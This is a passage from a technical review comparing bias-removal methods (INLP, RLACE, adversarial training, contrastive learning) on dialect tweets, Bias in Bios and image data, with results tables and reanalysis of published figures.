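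The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. The TNR (true negative rate) gap is the same difference between dialects as the TPR gap, but for the other sentiment class.

| Model | Accuracy | TPR gap | TNR gap | Hidden-layer leakage | Output leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
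| Three adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three, with penalty | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

INLP has by far the lowest hidden-layer leakage, and the adversaries do better on everything else. Three ordinary adversaries are no better than one. Han and colleagues think this is because adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights learn much the same thing. With the penalty, the TPR gap falls from 13.0 to 8.4, more than the variation between runs would explain, and accuracy varies less from run to run than with three ordinary adversaries. The penalty was meant to make the adversaries cover more of the hidden layer, but hidden-layer leakage is still 84.5%.

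### Why the hidden layer and the output disagree

With two classes, the sentiment decision depends only on the difference between the weighted sums for happy and sad, which corresponds to one direction in the 300-dimensional hidden layer. A probe can also use dialect information in the other 299 dimensions, even though that information doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose the hidden layer had just two numbers. The first, which the classifier uses, mixes sentiment with a little dialect, and the second contains only dialect. If adversarial training removes the dialect from the first number only, the output leakage falls to chance and the gaps close, but a probe on the hidden layer still detects dialect as well as before. A projection that deletes only the second number reduces hidden-layer leakage but leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged.

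The real results are less extreme but follow this pattern. One adversary lowers output leakage by almost 9 points and hidden-layer leakage by about 1. INLP lowers output leakage by 4 points and hidden-layer leakage by 19. After INLP, the two leakages are nearly equal, which suggests that most of the dialect information a linear probe can still find lies along the direction the sentiment classifier uses.

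The adversary receives the whole hidden layer, so it is less obvious why it should mainly affect that one direction, and Han and colleagues do not test this. One possible reason is that the encoder can get past its current adversary by shrinking a dialect signal instead of deleting it. If the encoder multiplies a feature by 0.01, an adversary whose weights change slowly will stop detecting it (the adversaries' learning rate here is a tenth of the main model's). A new probe can undo the change by making its own weight 100 times larger. The encoder cannot shrink the signal so easily along the sentiment direction because the main task needs it.

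The adversaries' lead on the two gaps and on output leakage is also less impressive than three separate wins would be, because on this test set the three measures are closely related. The simplest way to guess dialect from the output is to guess African-American English whenever the model predicts happy. If the model overpredicts the combinations that were common in training, this guess is right with probability

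$$\frac12+\frac{\text{TPR gap}+\text{TNR gap}}{4}$$

The formula gives 70.1% for the standard model, the same as the measured output leakage. It gives 66.5% for INLP (66.2% measured) and 60.4% for one adversary (61.5% measured). Output leakage therefore adds little information beyond the gaps.

Hidden-layer leakage, by contrast, is a poor guide to the gaps. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022), Shen, Han and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same tweets. One of them, called Gate, receives the dialect label as an input, and a probe recovers dialect from its hidden layer 100% of the time. Yet its TPR gap, taken as a root mean square over the two sentiment classes, is 9.9 points, compared with 9.6 for a model trained against three adversaries with the orthogonality penalty and 38.8 for a standard model. Across all the methods, the correlation between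 low leakage and small gaps was only 0.072. Shen and colleagues computed it from simulated samples based on five groups of methods, so the exact figure means little, but Gate alone shows that a model can encode dialect perfectly and still treat the two groups about as evenly as an adversarially trained one.

The adversary is thus the better choice for someone who releases only decisions. INLP better protects released vectors, at least against linear probes, but 66.6% is still well above chance. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods provides meaningful privacy.

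### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A method such as adversarial training can raise accuracy by stopping the model from relying on dialect. The standard model learns from the training data to use dialect as a clue to sentiment, but this clue is worthless in the balanced test data.

The published averages are enough to work out which tweets the gain comes from. A tweet is typical here if its combination of dialect and sentiment was common in training, and atypical if it was rare. The test set has equal numbers of each. Accuracy on typical tweets is the overall accuracy plus a quarter of the sum of the two gaps, and accuracy on atypical tweets is the overall accuracy minus the same amount. The last column below uses these two figures to estimate each model's accuracy on test data with the same skew as the training data.

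| Model | Typical tweets | Atypical tweets | Balanced test data | Skewed test data (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 91.6 | 51.5 | 71.6 | 83.6 |
| INLP | 85.0 | 52.1 | 68.5 | 78.4 |
| One adversary | 84.6 | 63.9 | 74.3 | 80.5 |
| Three, with penalty | 82.8 | 66.2 | 74.5 | 79.5 |

The standard model does barely better than chance on atypical tweets. One adversary loses 7 points on typical tweets and gains 12 on atypical ones, so it performs better overall when the two kinds are equally common. INLP loses almost as much on typical tweets but gains less than 1 point on atypical ones. INLP makes the model rely less on dialect without making it better at recognising sentiment.

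On skewed test data, every method would lower accuracy. One adversary would lower it by about 3 points instead of raising it by almost 3. Elazar and Goldberg observed a loss of this size in their skewed experiment, where one adversary lowered sentiment accuracy from 79.5% to 76.8%. So whether adversarial training improves accuracy depends on the test data. The adversary's lead over INLP depends less on the test data, but would still shrink from almost 6 points to about 2.

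Balanced test data still make sense if one believes the link between dialect and sentiment is an accident of how the training data were collected. If the same link holds wherever the model will be used, the skewed column better indicates its accuracy.

### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison favours INLP in one respect, because Han and colleagues measure leakage with a linear support vector machine and INLP works by repeatedly defeating linear classifiers. When Shen and colleagues used a neural network as the probe instead, it identified dialect 87.9% of the time for the standard model, 86.7% for INLP and 78.8% for the adversaries. This reversed INLP's advantage on the hidden layer, although the adversaries' leakage varied a good deal between runs.

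Han and colleagues attribute the high leakage from the adversarially trained models' hidden layers partly to the frozen encoder. A linear probe can predict dialect from DeepMoji's vectors 92.1% of the time, and adversarial training can change only the two layers above those vectors. Han and colleagues infer that the whole encoder would have to be trained against the adversary to have any chance of producing unbiased vectors.

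A later result shows that the frozen encoder cannot be the whole reason the adversary fails. Shen and colleagues also kept DeepMoji frozen, but they trained the layers above it with a contrastive loss, which pulls tweets with the same sentiment together and mixes the dialects. Leakage to the neural probe fell to 54.2%, with accuracy at 75.8%. The trainable layers can therefore discard nearly all the dialect information with a suitable training objective, though fine-tuning DeepMoji might still help an adversary.

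The tuning may also have contributed. Han and colleagues chose λ using accuracy and the gaps on development data, without trying to minimise hidden-layer leakage. A different λ might have removed more dialect from the hidden layer at some loss of accuracy. INLP has a similar setting, the number of rounds, which the paper does not report. The table therefore compares one setting of each method, though each could have produced a range of tradeoffs.

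INLP's accuracy is particularly hard to interpret because its final classifier is a support vector machine, whereas the other models use the network's own output layer. The results don't include a support vector machine trained on unprojected vectors, so it is unclear how much of the 3-point loss comes from the projection. It is also unclear which vectors INLP received. The method section describes them as the trained model's hidden layer, but the training details call them "fixed sentence representations", and a few lines earlier "sentence representations" refers to DeepMoji's 2,304-dimensional vectors. If INLP used those, it lacked the two trainable layers that all the other models had.

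INLP does not always reduce accuracy. Shen, Han and colleagues (2021) later reran it on the same tweets in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* and measured an accuracy of 72.8% with INLP and 72.1% without it.

The probe's training data also matter. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their probes on balanced data, even when the main model had trained on skewed data. On skewed data, a probe can predict dialect well just by recognising sentiment. Han and colleagues test their probe on balanced data but do not say whether they rebalanced its training data. If they trained it on the skewed tweets, it would have learned to rely partly on sentiment, which does not help on the balanced test set. The true linear leakage for every method could then be higher than the table shows.

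### INLP's own results on the tweets

Ravfogel and colleagues had already tested INLP on these tweets, at four levels of skew, in the paper that introduced it. At a skew of 80%, for example, 80% of the happy tweets are in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English. The researchers put a network with one hidden layer on top of DeepMoji, trained it to predict sentiment, applied INLP to the hidden layer and retrained the final linear layer.

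| Skew | Accuracy, before → after INLP | TPR gap, before → after INLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.15 |

INLP narrows the gap at every level of skew. Accuracy falls only slightly when dialect and sentiment are unrelated, but it falls by 17 points at the highest skew. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) saw the same tendency with their own erasure method. Hiding dialect reduced sentiment accuracy more when the sample of tweets was more skewed.

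Only part of INLP's 17-point loss is damage. Before INLP, accuracy rises with the skew, as one would expect if the test data were skewed too, making dialect a useful clue. The estimate above of 83.6% for Han and colleagues' standard model on skewed test data is almost exactly the 0.84 in this table.

If the test data were skewed, the drop in score has roughly two parts. A classifier that ignored dialect but was otherwise as good as the INLP model at 50% skew would score about 0.75 at any skew. The drop from 0.84 to 0.75 therefore comes from losing dialect as a clue to sentiment, which any successful removal would cause. The further drop from 0.75 to 0.67 comes from also losing information about sentiment itself.

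Running fewer rounds would have avoided some of that damage. Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice of number somewhat arbitrary, and an appendix plots accuracy and the TPR gap against the number of rounds for the 80% skew. Over the first 180 rounds, accuracy hardly changes while the gap shrinks a great deal. After that, both fall more steeply. Each round removes one dimension, so the hidden layer can apparently lose 180 dimensions with little effect on sentiment accuracy, and stopping there would have given a much better tradeoff than the one in the table.

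The INLP experiments had no adversarial baseline. The closest comparison is Elazar and Goldberg's skewed run, in which accuracy fell by 2.7 points with one adversary and by 8 with five. Both losses are smaller than INLP's 17 points, but these results don't show which method is better. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small recurrent encoder from scratch and reported leakage, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues used DeepMoji and reported the TPR gap. There is no common measure of how much information each method removed, so INLP's larger loss could mean that it removed more.

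The tweets are still used as a benchmark, but comparisons do not always include an adversarially trained encoder. *MUtE* (2026), for example, tests a new erasure method on DeepMoji vectors of these tweets against LEACE and four nonlinear methods, none of which trains an encoder through gradient reversal.

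## Occupation and gender in biographies: RLACE and INLP against gradient reversal

In the tweet comparison, INLP and the adversaries used different final classifiers and perhaps different vectors. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues made a more uniform comparison by running RLACE, INLP and gradient reversal on the same pretrained network, using the Bias in Bios collection. The main task is to predict a person's occupation, and the protected attribute is gender.

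The network is BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It computes a vector for each word or word fragment in a text, and one more for a marker at the start. The marker's vector in the last layer represents the whole biography. Ravfogel and colleagues compare three kinds of model:

- Frozen BERT keeps its pretrained weights. Only a logistic regression classifier on top learns to predict occupation.
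- Fine-tuned BERT adjusts all its weights to predict occupation.
- Adversarially fine-tuned BERT does the same, but a gender classifier also sends its gradient back through a reversal layer. This adversary is either linear or an MLP (multilayer perceptron), here a small network with one hidden layer of 300 units.

RLACE and INLP work on the vectors from the first two models. Ravfogel and colleagues first shorten these vectors to 300 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. After the projection, they retrain the linear occupation classifier and then train a new probe to predict gender. Always guessing the most common class gives an accuracy of 53.5% for gender and 30.0% for occupation.

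The table below gives the published results, averaged over five runs for the fine-tuned models. The TPR gap is the root mean square over the 28 occupations. The last column is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its percentage of women. A high value means the classifier tends to favour whichever gender is more common in an occupation.

| Model | Probe accuracy on gender | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Correlation with share of women |
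| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| Frozen, RLACE, 1 dimension | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| Frozen, RLACE, 100 dimensions | 52.8 | 77.3 | 0.102 | 0.615 |
| Frozen, INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0 | 79.1 | 0.137 | 0.816 |
| Frozen, INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 | 0.604 |
| Fine-tuned | 96.9 | 85.1 | 0.123 | 0.810 |
| Fine-tuned, RLACE, 1 dimension | 54.6 | 85.1 | 0.117 | 0.794 |
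| Fine-tuned, RLACE, 100 dimensions | 54.3 | 85.0 | 0.115 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 1 dimension | 93.5 | 85.1 | 0.122 | 0.808 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.0 | 85.0 | 0.113 | 0.797 |
| Fine-tuned, MLP adversary | 99.6 | 84.9 | 0.128 | 0.840 |
| Fine-tuned, linear adversary | 99.2 | 84.9 | 0.124 | 0.827 |

### One dimension or a hundred

RLACE removes a single dimension and lowers the gender probe's accuracy nearly to that of always guessing the majority class, while occupation accuracy falls by at most 0.3 points. One round of INLP barely lowers the probe's accuracy, and it takes about 100 rounds to match RLACE. By the equal-means theorem, removing one dimension is enough to erase an attribute with two values, whether the method is RLACE or LEACE.

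INLP's extra rounds reduce occupation accuracy much more with frozen BERT than with fine-tuned BERT. Accuracy falls from 79.1% to 71.9% with frozen BERT, but by only 0.1 points with fine-tuned BERT, although INLP again removes a third of the 300 dimensions. Fine-tuning probably concentrates the information about occupation in a few strong directions (a linear classifier for 28 occupations needs at most 27), whereas the pretrained network may spread weaker clues over many.

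The number of dimensions does not fully explain the damage. In one run, RLACE also removes 100 dimensions from the frozen vectors, but it loses 1.9 points, compared with 7.2 for INLP. Each round of INLP removes a direction that a newly trained gender classifier uses, and that direction can also contain clues to occupation. Removing more dimensions after the first does little to improve RLACE's objective, so the objective does not particularly favor directions containing those clues for the other 99.

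### Adversaries that seemed to succeed

A new probe predicts gender from both adversarially trained networks with more than 99% accuracy, slightly higher than for the network trained without an adversary. Their TPR gaps are no smaller than that network's either. Yet Ravfogel and colleagues report that the adversary's own accuracy on gender always ended below 55%, which they note people commonly interpret as successful removal.

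In a footnote, they explain that the adversaries' performance fell to near chance during training, but this did not generalise to new adversaries at test time. They add that Elazar and Goldberg had observed the same thing to a lesser degree. In that study, a new probe scored 7 points higher than the training adversary, compared with at least 44 points here.

One likely reason for the larger difference is that gender is much easier to predict from a biography than dialect is from a tweet. The biographies contain words like "he" and "she", and a linear probe on frozen BERT almost always predicts gender correctly. BERT is also far larger than Elazar and Goldberg's recurrent encoder, so it can encode gender in more ways that one particular adversary doesn't detect.

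Gradient reversal may even encourage the network to keep information about gender. The reversed gradient raises the adversary's loss, which is highest when the adversary is confidently wrong, not when it is unsure. To make it wrong, the encoder has to move men's biographies one way and women's the other, which requires detecting gender. When the adversary adapts, the encoder can move them again. The two groups could then stay far apart throughout training while the adversary scores near chance. Ravfogel and colleagues do not test this explanation, but *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) similarly suggests, based on experiments on census data, that adversarial methods may only hide an attribute from their own adversary without removing it.

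### How well tuned was the adversary?

Ravfogel and colleagues call gradient reversal the commonly used way to remove concepts and include it as a baseline. They trained the network on 30,000 batches of ten biographies, slightly more than one pass through the 255,710 training examples. (Elazar and Goldberg trained for 50 passes, though on a much smaller network.) Their brief description of the training gives no value for λ, the weight of the adversary's gradient, and mentions no search for a good one. Han and colleagues did tune λ for their tweet experiment, and their single adversary more than halved the TPR gap.

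Ravfogel and colleagues also chose the final version differently for different methods. For the fine-tuned network, they kept the weights with the lowest loss on development data, and they say they did the same for the adversarial networks. If that was the occupation loss, they did not consider gender when choosing the weights. RLACE instead selects the projection after which a fully trained gender classifier performs worst, and the first column of the table measures almost exactly this performance. One could choose among versions of an adversarially trained encoder in the same way.

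A larger λ alone would probably not have fixed the problem, because the existing λ was already large enough for the encoder to bring its adversary below 55%. The adversary did not adapt quickly enough to the encoder's changes, and this is clearest for the linear adversary. Ordinary training reliably finds a nearly optimal linear classifier for fixed vectors, and the new probe reached 99.2%, so the linear adversary was very far from the best linear classifier. More adversary updates for each encoder update, or occasionally starting a fresh adversary, would address this more directly.

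In *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025), an ensemble of adversaries reaches a smaller TPR gap than INLP on the same collection, 6.1 points against 7.9, but it predicts only 60.2% of occupations correctly, against 74.3% for INLP. Part of the smaller gap may come from the lower accuracy, since a classifier that recognises fewer people of either gender has less room for a difference between the two. On other data, an adversary has also leaked less than INLP. The failure of gradient reversal in Ravfogel and colleagues' table is therefore good evidence against a short, apparently untuned run of that method, but weaker evidence about the best that adversarial training can do.

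### Two versions of the results

A November 2024 revision of the paper gives different figures for this experiment, based on three runs. The table compares the probe's accuracy on gender in the two versions.

| Fine-tuned BERT | Published, 2022 | Revision, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 96.9 | 85.4 |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| RLACE, 1 dimension | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.0 | 62.8 |
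| MLP adversary | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| Linear adversary | 99.2 | 99.4 |

In the revision, occupation accuracy is 83.4% after RLACE, 83.7% after 100 rounds of INLP, 83.7% with the MLP adversary and 84.7% with the linear one. For frozen BERT, accuracy falls from 79.9% to 71.3% when INLP removes 50 dimensions, but only to 79.2% when RLACE removes one. The main findings are the same in both versions, except that 100 rounds of INLP no longer reduce the probe's accuracy to chance.

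The odd figure is the 85.4% for the network with no removal at all. Taken at face value, it would mean that adversarial training made gender 13 to 14 points easier to predict. But the figure is almost certainly too low, because the same vectors allow 96.3% after one round of INLP, and a projection cannot add linear information. If a probe with weights $w$ works on the projected vectors, then

$$w\cdot(Px)=(P^{\top}w)\cdot x$$

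so a probe with weights $P^{\top}w$ gives exactly the same answers on the original vectors. The best linear probe on the untreated network must therefore be right about 96% of the time or more. Shortening the vectors with principal component analysis does not affect the argument, since that step is linear too.

The probe behind the 85.4% may have stopped training too early or been regularised too strongly to use a faint signal, or the figure may be a copying error. The paper does not give enough detail to tell which. Unlike the 85.4%, the published figure of 96.9% does not conflict with the rows below it, and an independent experiment supports a high value. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, fine-tuned BERT on the same task and recovered gender 98.5% of the time, though with a nonlinear probe.

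Even in the published version, the untreated network leaks 2 to 3 points less than the adversarially trained ones, which is more than the variation between runs. This difference may have a real cause. Predicting occupation requires little information about gender, so fine-tuning on that task alone could weaken the gender signal. An adversary that forces the encoder to encode gender would counteract this.

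The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning a model to predict occupation makes gender harder to extract. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) measures this with compression, a score that is higher when a probe needs fewer examples to predict gender well. Fine-tuning RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the biographies lowered the score from 10.1 to 4.1. Iskander and colleagues found that the score also fell for BERT, from 30.8 to 13.6, but rose for RoBERTa, from 11.1 to 17.3.

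The other half of the explanation, that trying to reduce bias can strengthen the gender signal, has some indirect support. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, found that debiasing sometimes increased the gender information inside a model while reducing bias in its outputs. They tested four methods, but gradient reversal was not one of them.

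### Low leakage with almost the same TPR gap

Removing the gender information that a linear probe detects barely narrows the TPR gap between men and women in fine-tuned BERT, which suggests that most of the gap has another source. RLACE lowers the probe's accuracy by 42 points, but the gap only goes from 0.123 to 0.117, well within the variation between runs. The correlation between the gap and the share of women also stays near 0.8. In frozen BERT, the gap falls by about a quarter with RLACE and a third with 100 rounds of INLP.

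The 2024 revision shows the same small effect, a fall from 0.026 to 0.022, but on a different scale. The scale may differ because these figures leave out the square root in the formula for the gap. With it, they would be 0.16 and 0.15, much closer to other results for BERT on these biographies.

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the connection between predicting gender from the representation and the TPR gap "is not clear cut" and needs further study. Iskander and colleagues obtained nearly the same result when they reran both methods. For fine-tuned BERT, the gap fell from 13.5 points to 12.9 with RLACE and 12.7 with INLP. For fine-tuned RoBERTa, neither method lowered it by more than 0.4 points.

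In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues had reported a larger effect for frozen BERT, where 300 rounds of INLP cut the TPR gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and occupation accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. With word counts in place of BERT vectors, 100 rounds cut the gap from 0.203 to 0.124, and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%.

The larger effect may come from training each gender classifier on people from a single occupation, a step that the later paper does not mention for RLACE or INLP. Without this step, a projection can hide gender in the dataset as a whole but leave it detectable within individual occupations.

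Suppose the data contain equal numbers of male surgeons, female surgeons, male nurses and female nurses, and one number in the vector averages +1 for male surgeons and female nurses and −1 for the other two groups. The average is 0 for both men and women, so no linear predictor can use this number to predict gender with a lower loss than a constant guess. But if a high value raises the occupation classifier's score for "surgeon", the classifier will recognise more male surgeons than female surgeons.

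Fine-tuning may also limit what projection can remove, because a projection at the last layer is applied after BERT has processed the text. If earlier layers have learned that "she" makes "surgeon" less likely, that effect is already part of the features that indicate occupation, and removing one direction, or even 100, may leave much of it in place. This could explain why projection has a smaller effect on fine-tuned networks than on frozen ones, though none of these experiments isolates the cause.

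The mismatch may also be smaller when leakage is measured with a stronger probe. After RLACE, Iskander and colleagues' nonlinear probe still recovered gender from fine-tuned BERT 98.3% of the time. Their nonlinear erasure method reduced this to 65.5%. It also reduced the TPR gap from 13.5 to 9.6 points, while occupation accuracy fell by 1.5 points. So the TPR gap may depend partly on gender information that linear probes miss.

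Changes to the training data can also affect leakage and fairness differently. Orgad and colleagues deleted names and gendered words from the biographies before fine-tuning RoBERTa. The compression score for gender dropped from 4.1 to 1.7, but the correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. When they instead discarded biographies until each occupation had as many men as women, the correlation fell to 0.32, and compression did not change significantly.

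When Orgad and colleagues then retrained only the classification layer, the correlation rose again to 0.70. The gender information was still in the vectors, and the new layer used it. High leakage can therefore matter even when the current classifier has a small gap, because someone may later train another classifier on the same representation.

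## Four datasets under one protocol, with training times

In *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021), Shen and colleagues ran INLP and an adversarial method on four datasets, tuned both by the same rule, and measured how long training took. The adversaries in the biography comparison, by contrast, were apparently untuned. INLP and the adversary were both baselines for the paper's own method, the contrastive loss mentioned earlier.

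The first dataset is the dialect tweets, with the same skewed training data and balanced test data as before. The second contains about 45,000 tweets labeled by whether they contain hate speech, and the protected attribute is whether the author is older than 29. The third is Bias in Bios, with gender as the protected attribute. The fourth, imSitu, consists of photographs of people doing 211 different activities. Each activity has only about 110 images, so Shen and colleagues merged the activities into 12 broader classes. The protected attribute is again gender.

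On every dataset, a fixed pretrained encoder feeds two trainable layers of 300 units. INLP starts from the output of these layers after ordinary training. The adversarial method is the three-adversary ensemble with the orthogonality penalty from the earlier tweet study. The leakage probe is a linear support vector machine.

### The selection rule and the composite score

The results depend on the number of rounds chosen for INLP and the λ chosen for the adversary. Shen and colleagues first found the best accuracy each method could reach on development data. They then chose the setting with the smallest TPR gap whose accuracy stayed "as close as possible" to that best value. They give no tolerance, so the rule leaves some room for judgement. They did not use leakage to choose the setting.

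To rank the methods, they combine four measures into one score:

$$\tfrac12 N(\text{accuracy})+\tfrac14 N(1-\text{TPR gap})+\tfrac18 N(1-\text{hidden leakage})+\tfrac18 N(1-\text{output leakage})$$

$N$ divides each value by the highest value any method reached on that dataset, so a method that is best on every measure scores 1.

On the tweets, INLP and the adversary both score 0.84. A useless model that maps every tweet to the same vector and labels it happy would have 50% accuracy, a TPR gap of zero and 50% leakage. Adding it to the comparison would give it a score of 0.83, and the new maxima would lower INLP and the adversary to about 0.80. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the score.

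| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | Hidden-layer leakage | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets | Standard | 72.1 | 40.2 | 85.8 | 1.0× |
| | INLP | 72.8 | 36.8 | 68.2 | not reported |
| | Three adversaries | 74.5 | 30.6 | 82.0 | 6.5× |
| Hate speech | Standard | 85.0 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 1.0× |
| | INLP | 83.8 | 13.4 | 56.8 | not reported |
| | Three adversaries | 84.0 | 17.3 | 58.4 | 7.6× |
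| Biographies | Standard | 82.2 | 16.7 | 99.2 | 1.0× |
| | INLP | 79.4 | 15.5 | 92.8 | not reported |
| | Three adversaries | 79.7 | 16.8 | 71.4 | 2.8× |
| Images | Standard | 59.0 | 11.8 | 72.8 | 1.0× |
| | INLP | 57.4 | 10.5 | 60.1 | not reported |
| | Three adversaries | 58.4 | 10.6 | 67.3 | 4.5× |

All figures are averages over ten runs. The adversary is more accurate than INLP on every dataset, but by less than half a point on hate speech and biographies. The adversary has the smaller TPR gap on tweets, INLP has the smaller one on hate speech and biographies, and they are level on images.

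### Why the leakage ranking flips

INLP leaks 14 points less than the adversary on tweets but 21 points more on biographies. The biography figures vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 6.2 points for INLP and 7.4 for the adversary, but the 21-point difference is about three times as large as either.

With enough rounds, INLP can bring a linear probe close to guessing, as it did on frozen BERT after 100 rounds in the RLACE experiment, so its 92.8% on biographies does not show a limit of the method. On biographies, it had probably run for far fewer rounds. It had already lost almost 3 points of accuracy, and a rule that puts accuracy first would reject settings with more rounds. On the tweets, hiding dialect does not reduce accuracy on balanced data, so the same rule allows more removal.

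The adversary's 71.4% is more surprising, because new probes in the RLACE experiment recovered gender more than 99% of the time after adversarial training. Tuning may not fully explain the difference, since the setups also differ in other ways, including the number of adversaries and the fixed encoder. Still, gradient reversal can remove much of the gender information that a linear probe uses. But the TPR gap in the decisions stayed at about 17 points.

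The number of occupations may be part of the reason. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with only nurses and surgeons. The TPR gap was 16.7 points for the standard model, 15.8 for INLP and 10.4 for the adversary, and accuracy barely changed. The adversary therefore cut the gap by more than a third, although they write that neither baseline reduces it effectively. Their own method cut the gap to 4.9 points but lowered accuracy by 2 points.

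### A probable misprint in the image results

In the table, INLP has lower hidden-layer leakage on images than the adversary, 60.1% against 67.3%. But the paper's text describes the adversary as better on this measure and the contrastive method, at 64.4%, as the best.

The composite scores suggest that the text is right. If INLP's leakage were 60.1%, the formula would give INLP the highest score, 0.98, and the contrastive method 0.96, but the printed scores are 0.97 and 0.98. The formula gives all five printed scores for this dataset if INLP's leakage was between about 66% and 69%. On the other three datasets, it reproduces the printed scores to within 0.01. The 60.1 may be a slip for something like 68.1, in which case INLP and the adversary leak about equally on images.

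### What the training times include

The adversarial method took 2.8 to 7.6 times as much GPU time as the standard model, and the contrastive method took 0.9 to 1.9 times as much. The paper gives no time for INLP and doesn't explain why. INLP starts from a trained standard model, so its total must be higher than the standard model's, but we can't tell how much time the projections add.

These ratios would probably be smaller if the whole network were trained. With the encoder fixed, the standard model trains only two small layers and a classifier, so three adversaries are a large addition. If all of BERT were trained too, the adversaries would add little to each training step, though training might still need more steps.

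However, the ratios leave out tuning time. Each value of λ requires a new training run, whereas a single run of INLP yields a result for every number of rounds. In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022), the same researchers tried seven values of λ on the tweets. At 6.5 times the standard training time per run, that search would take as long as about 45 standard runs. Only two of the seven values gave results that no other value beat on both accuracy and the TPR gap.

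### Three tunings of the same methods

INLP lost about 3 points of accuracy in the earlier tweet study but gained 0.7 here. Leakage after INLP was nearly the same in both, 66.6% and 68.2%, so the amount removed probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The most likely reason is that INLP started from different vectors. Shen and colleagues applied it to the trained hidden layer, where sentiment should occupy a few strong directions that are easy to keep. The earlier study may not have done so, and its final classifier also differed.

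A third set of results for the same tweets comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, a software library that implements 14 methods for reducing bias. It saves the model after each pass through the data, and researchers can then pick the best version and setting by a common criterion. One such criterion is the distance to the optimum, or DTO. With accuracy and the TPR gap in percentage points, it is

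$$\text{DTO}=\sqrt{(100-\text{accuracy})^2+(\text{TPR gap})^2}$$

and lower is better. The table below gives accuracy and the TPR gap from the three studies. The gaps in the first column combine that study's separate gaps for happy and sad tweets into a root mean square, so that they match the others.

| Tweets | Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) | Shen and colleagues (2021) | *fairlib* (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
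| Standard | 71.6 / 40.9 | 72.1 / 40.2 | 72.3 / 38.8 |
| INLP | 68.5 / 33.8 | 72.8 / 36.8 | 73.3 / 14.4 |
| Three adversaries, with penalty | 74.5 / 18.4 | 74.5 / 30.6 | 75.6 / 9.6 |

INLP's gap ranges from 14 to 37 points across studies, and the adversaries' from 10 to 31. The standard model's results hardly change, so the data and the basic network do not explain this variation. Within any one study, the two methods are at most 15 points apart. How researchers tuned a method therefore mattered more than which method they used, although the adversaries did better every time.

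On biographies, retuning changed the ranking. The three adversaries had previously lost 2.5 points of accuracy without narrowing the gap. In *fairlib*, they cut the gap from 14.9 to 9.4 points and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. INLP cut it to 11.4 points and lost no accuracy. The INLP result comes from a single run, because the outcome after a given number of rounds depends heavily on the random seed.

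The researchers attribute the improvement in both methods to better tuning and model selection. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* reuses the 2021 results for the adversary and acknowledges that INLP and the adversary followed the setups of their original papers. It also reports a TPR gap of 13.5 points for INLP on biographies, compared with 15.5 in the 2021 paper, although the selection rule and the other baselines' figures are the same.

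INLP's advantage in leakage on tweets also disappears in the later experiments with the library that used a neural network as the probe. For biographies, *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) reprints that probe's accuracy as 97.6% after INLP and 88.6% after adversarial training.

The same paper reports results for an adversary tuned on biography vectors from a newer encoder built on Mistral, a large language model. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.8%, the TPR gap from 13.9 to 9.7 points, and leakage from 97.9% to 89.1%. Leakage varied by about 8 points between runs. The experiment did not include a projection method.

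### The winner under seven selection rules

In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) tested the effect of model selection by taking models already trained with *fairlib* and changing only the rule for choosing among them. The task is again to predict occupation from a biography, but with four protected groups, based on gender and whether the person's home country is wealthy. The adversarial methods are a single adversary, the three-adversary ensemble, and a version whose adversaries also receive the true occupation.

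Each rule selects a model using development data, and the table shows that model's DTO on test data. "Fairness" is 100 minus the TPR gap.

| Selection rule | INLP | One adversary | Three adversaries | Adversaries with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
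| Highest accuracy, fairness up at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, accuracy down at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
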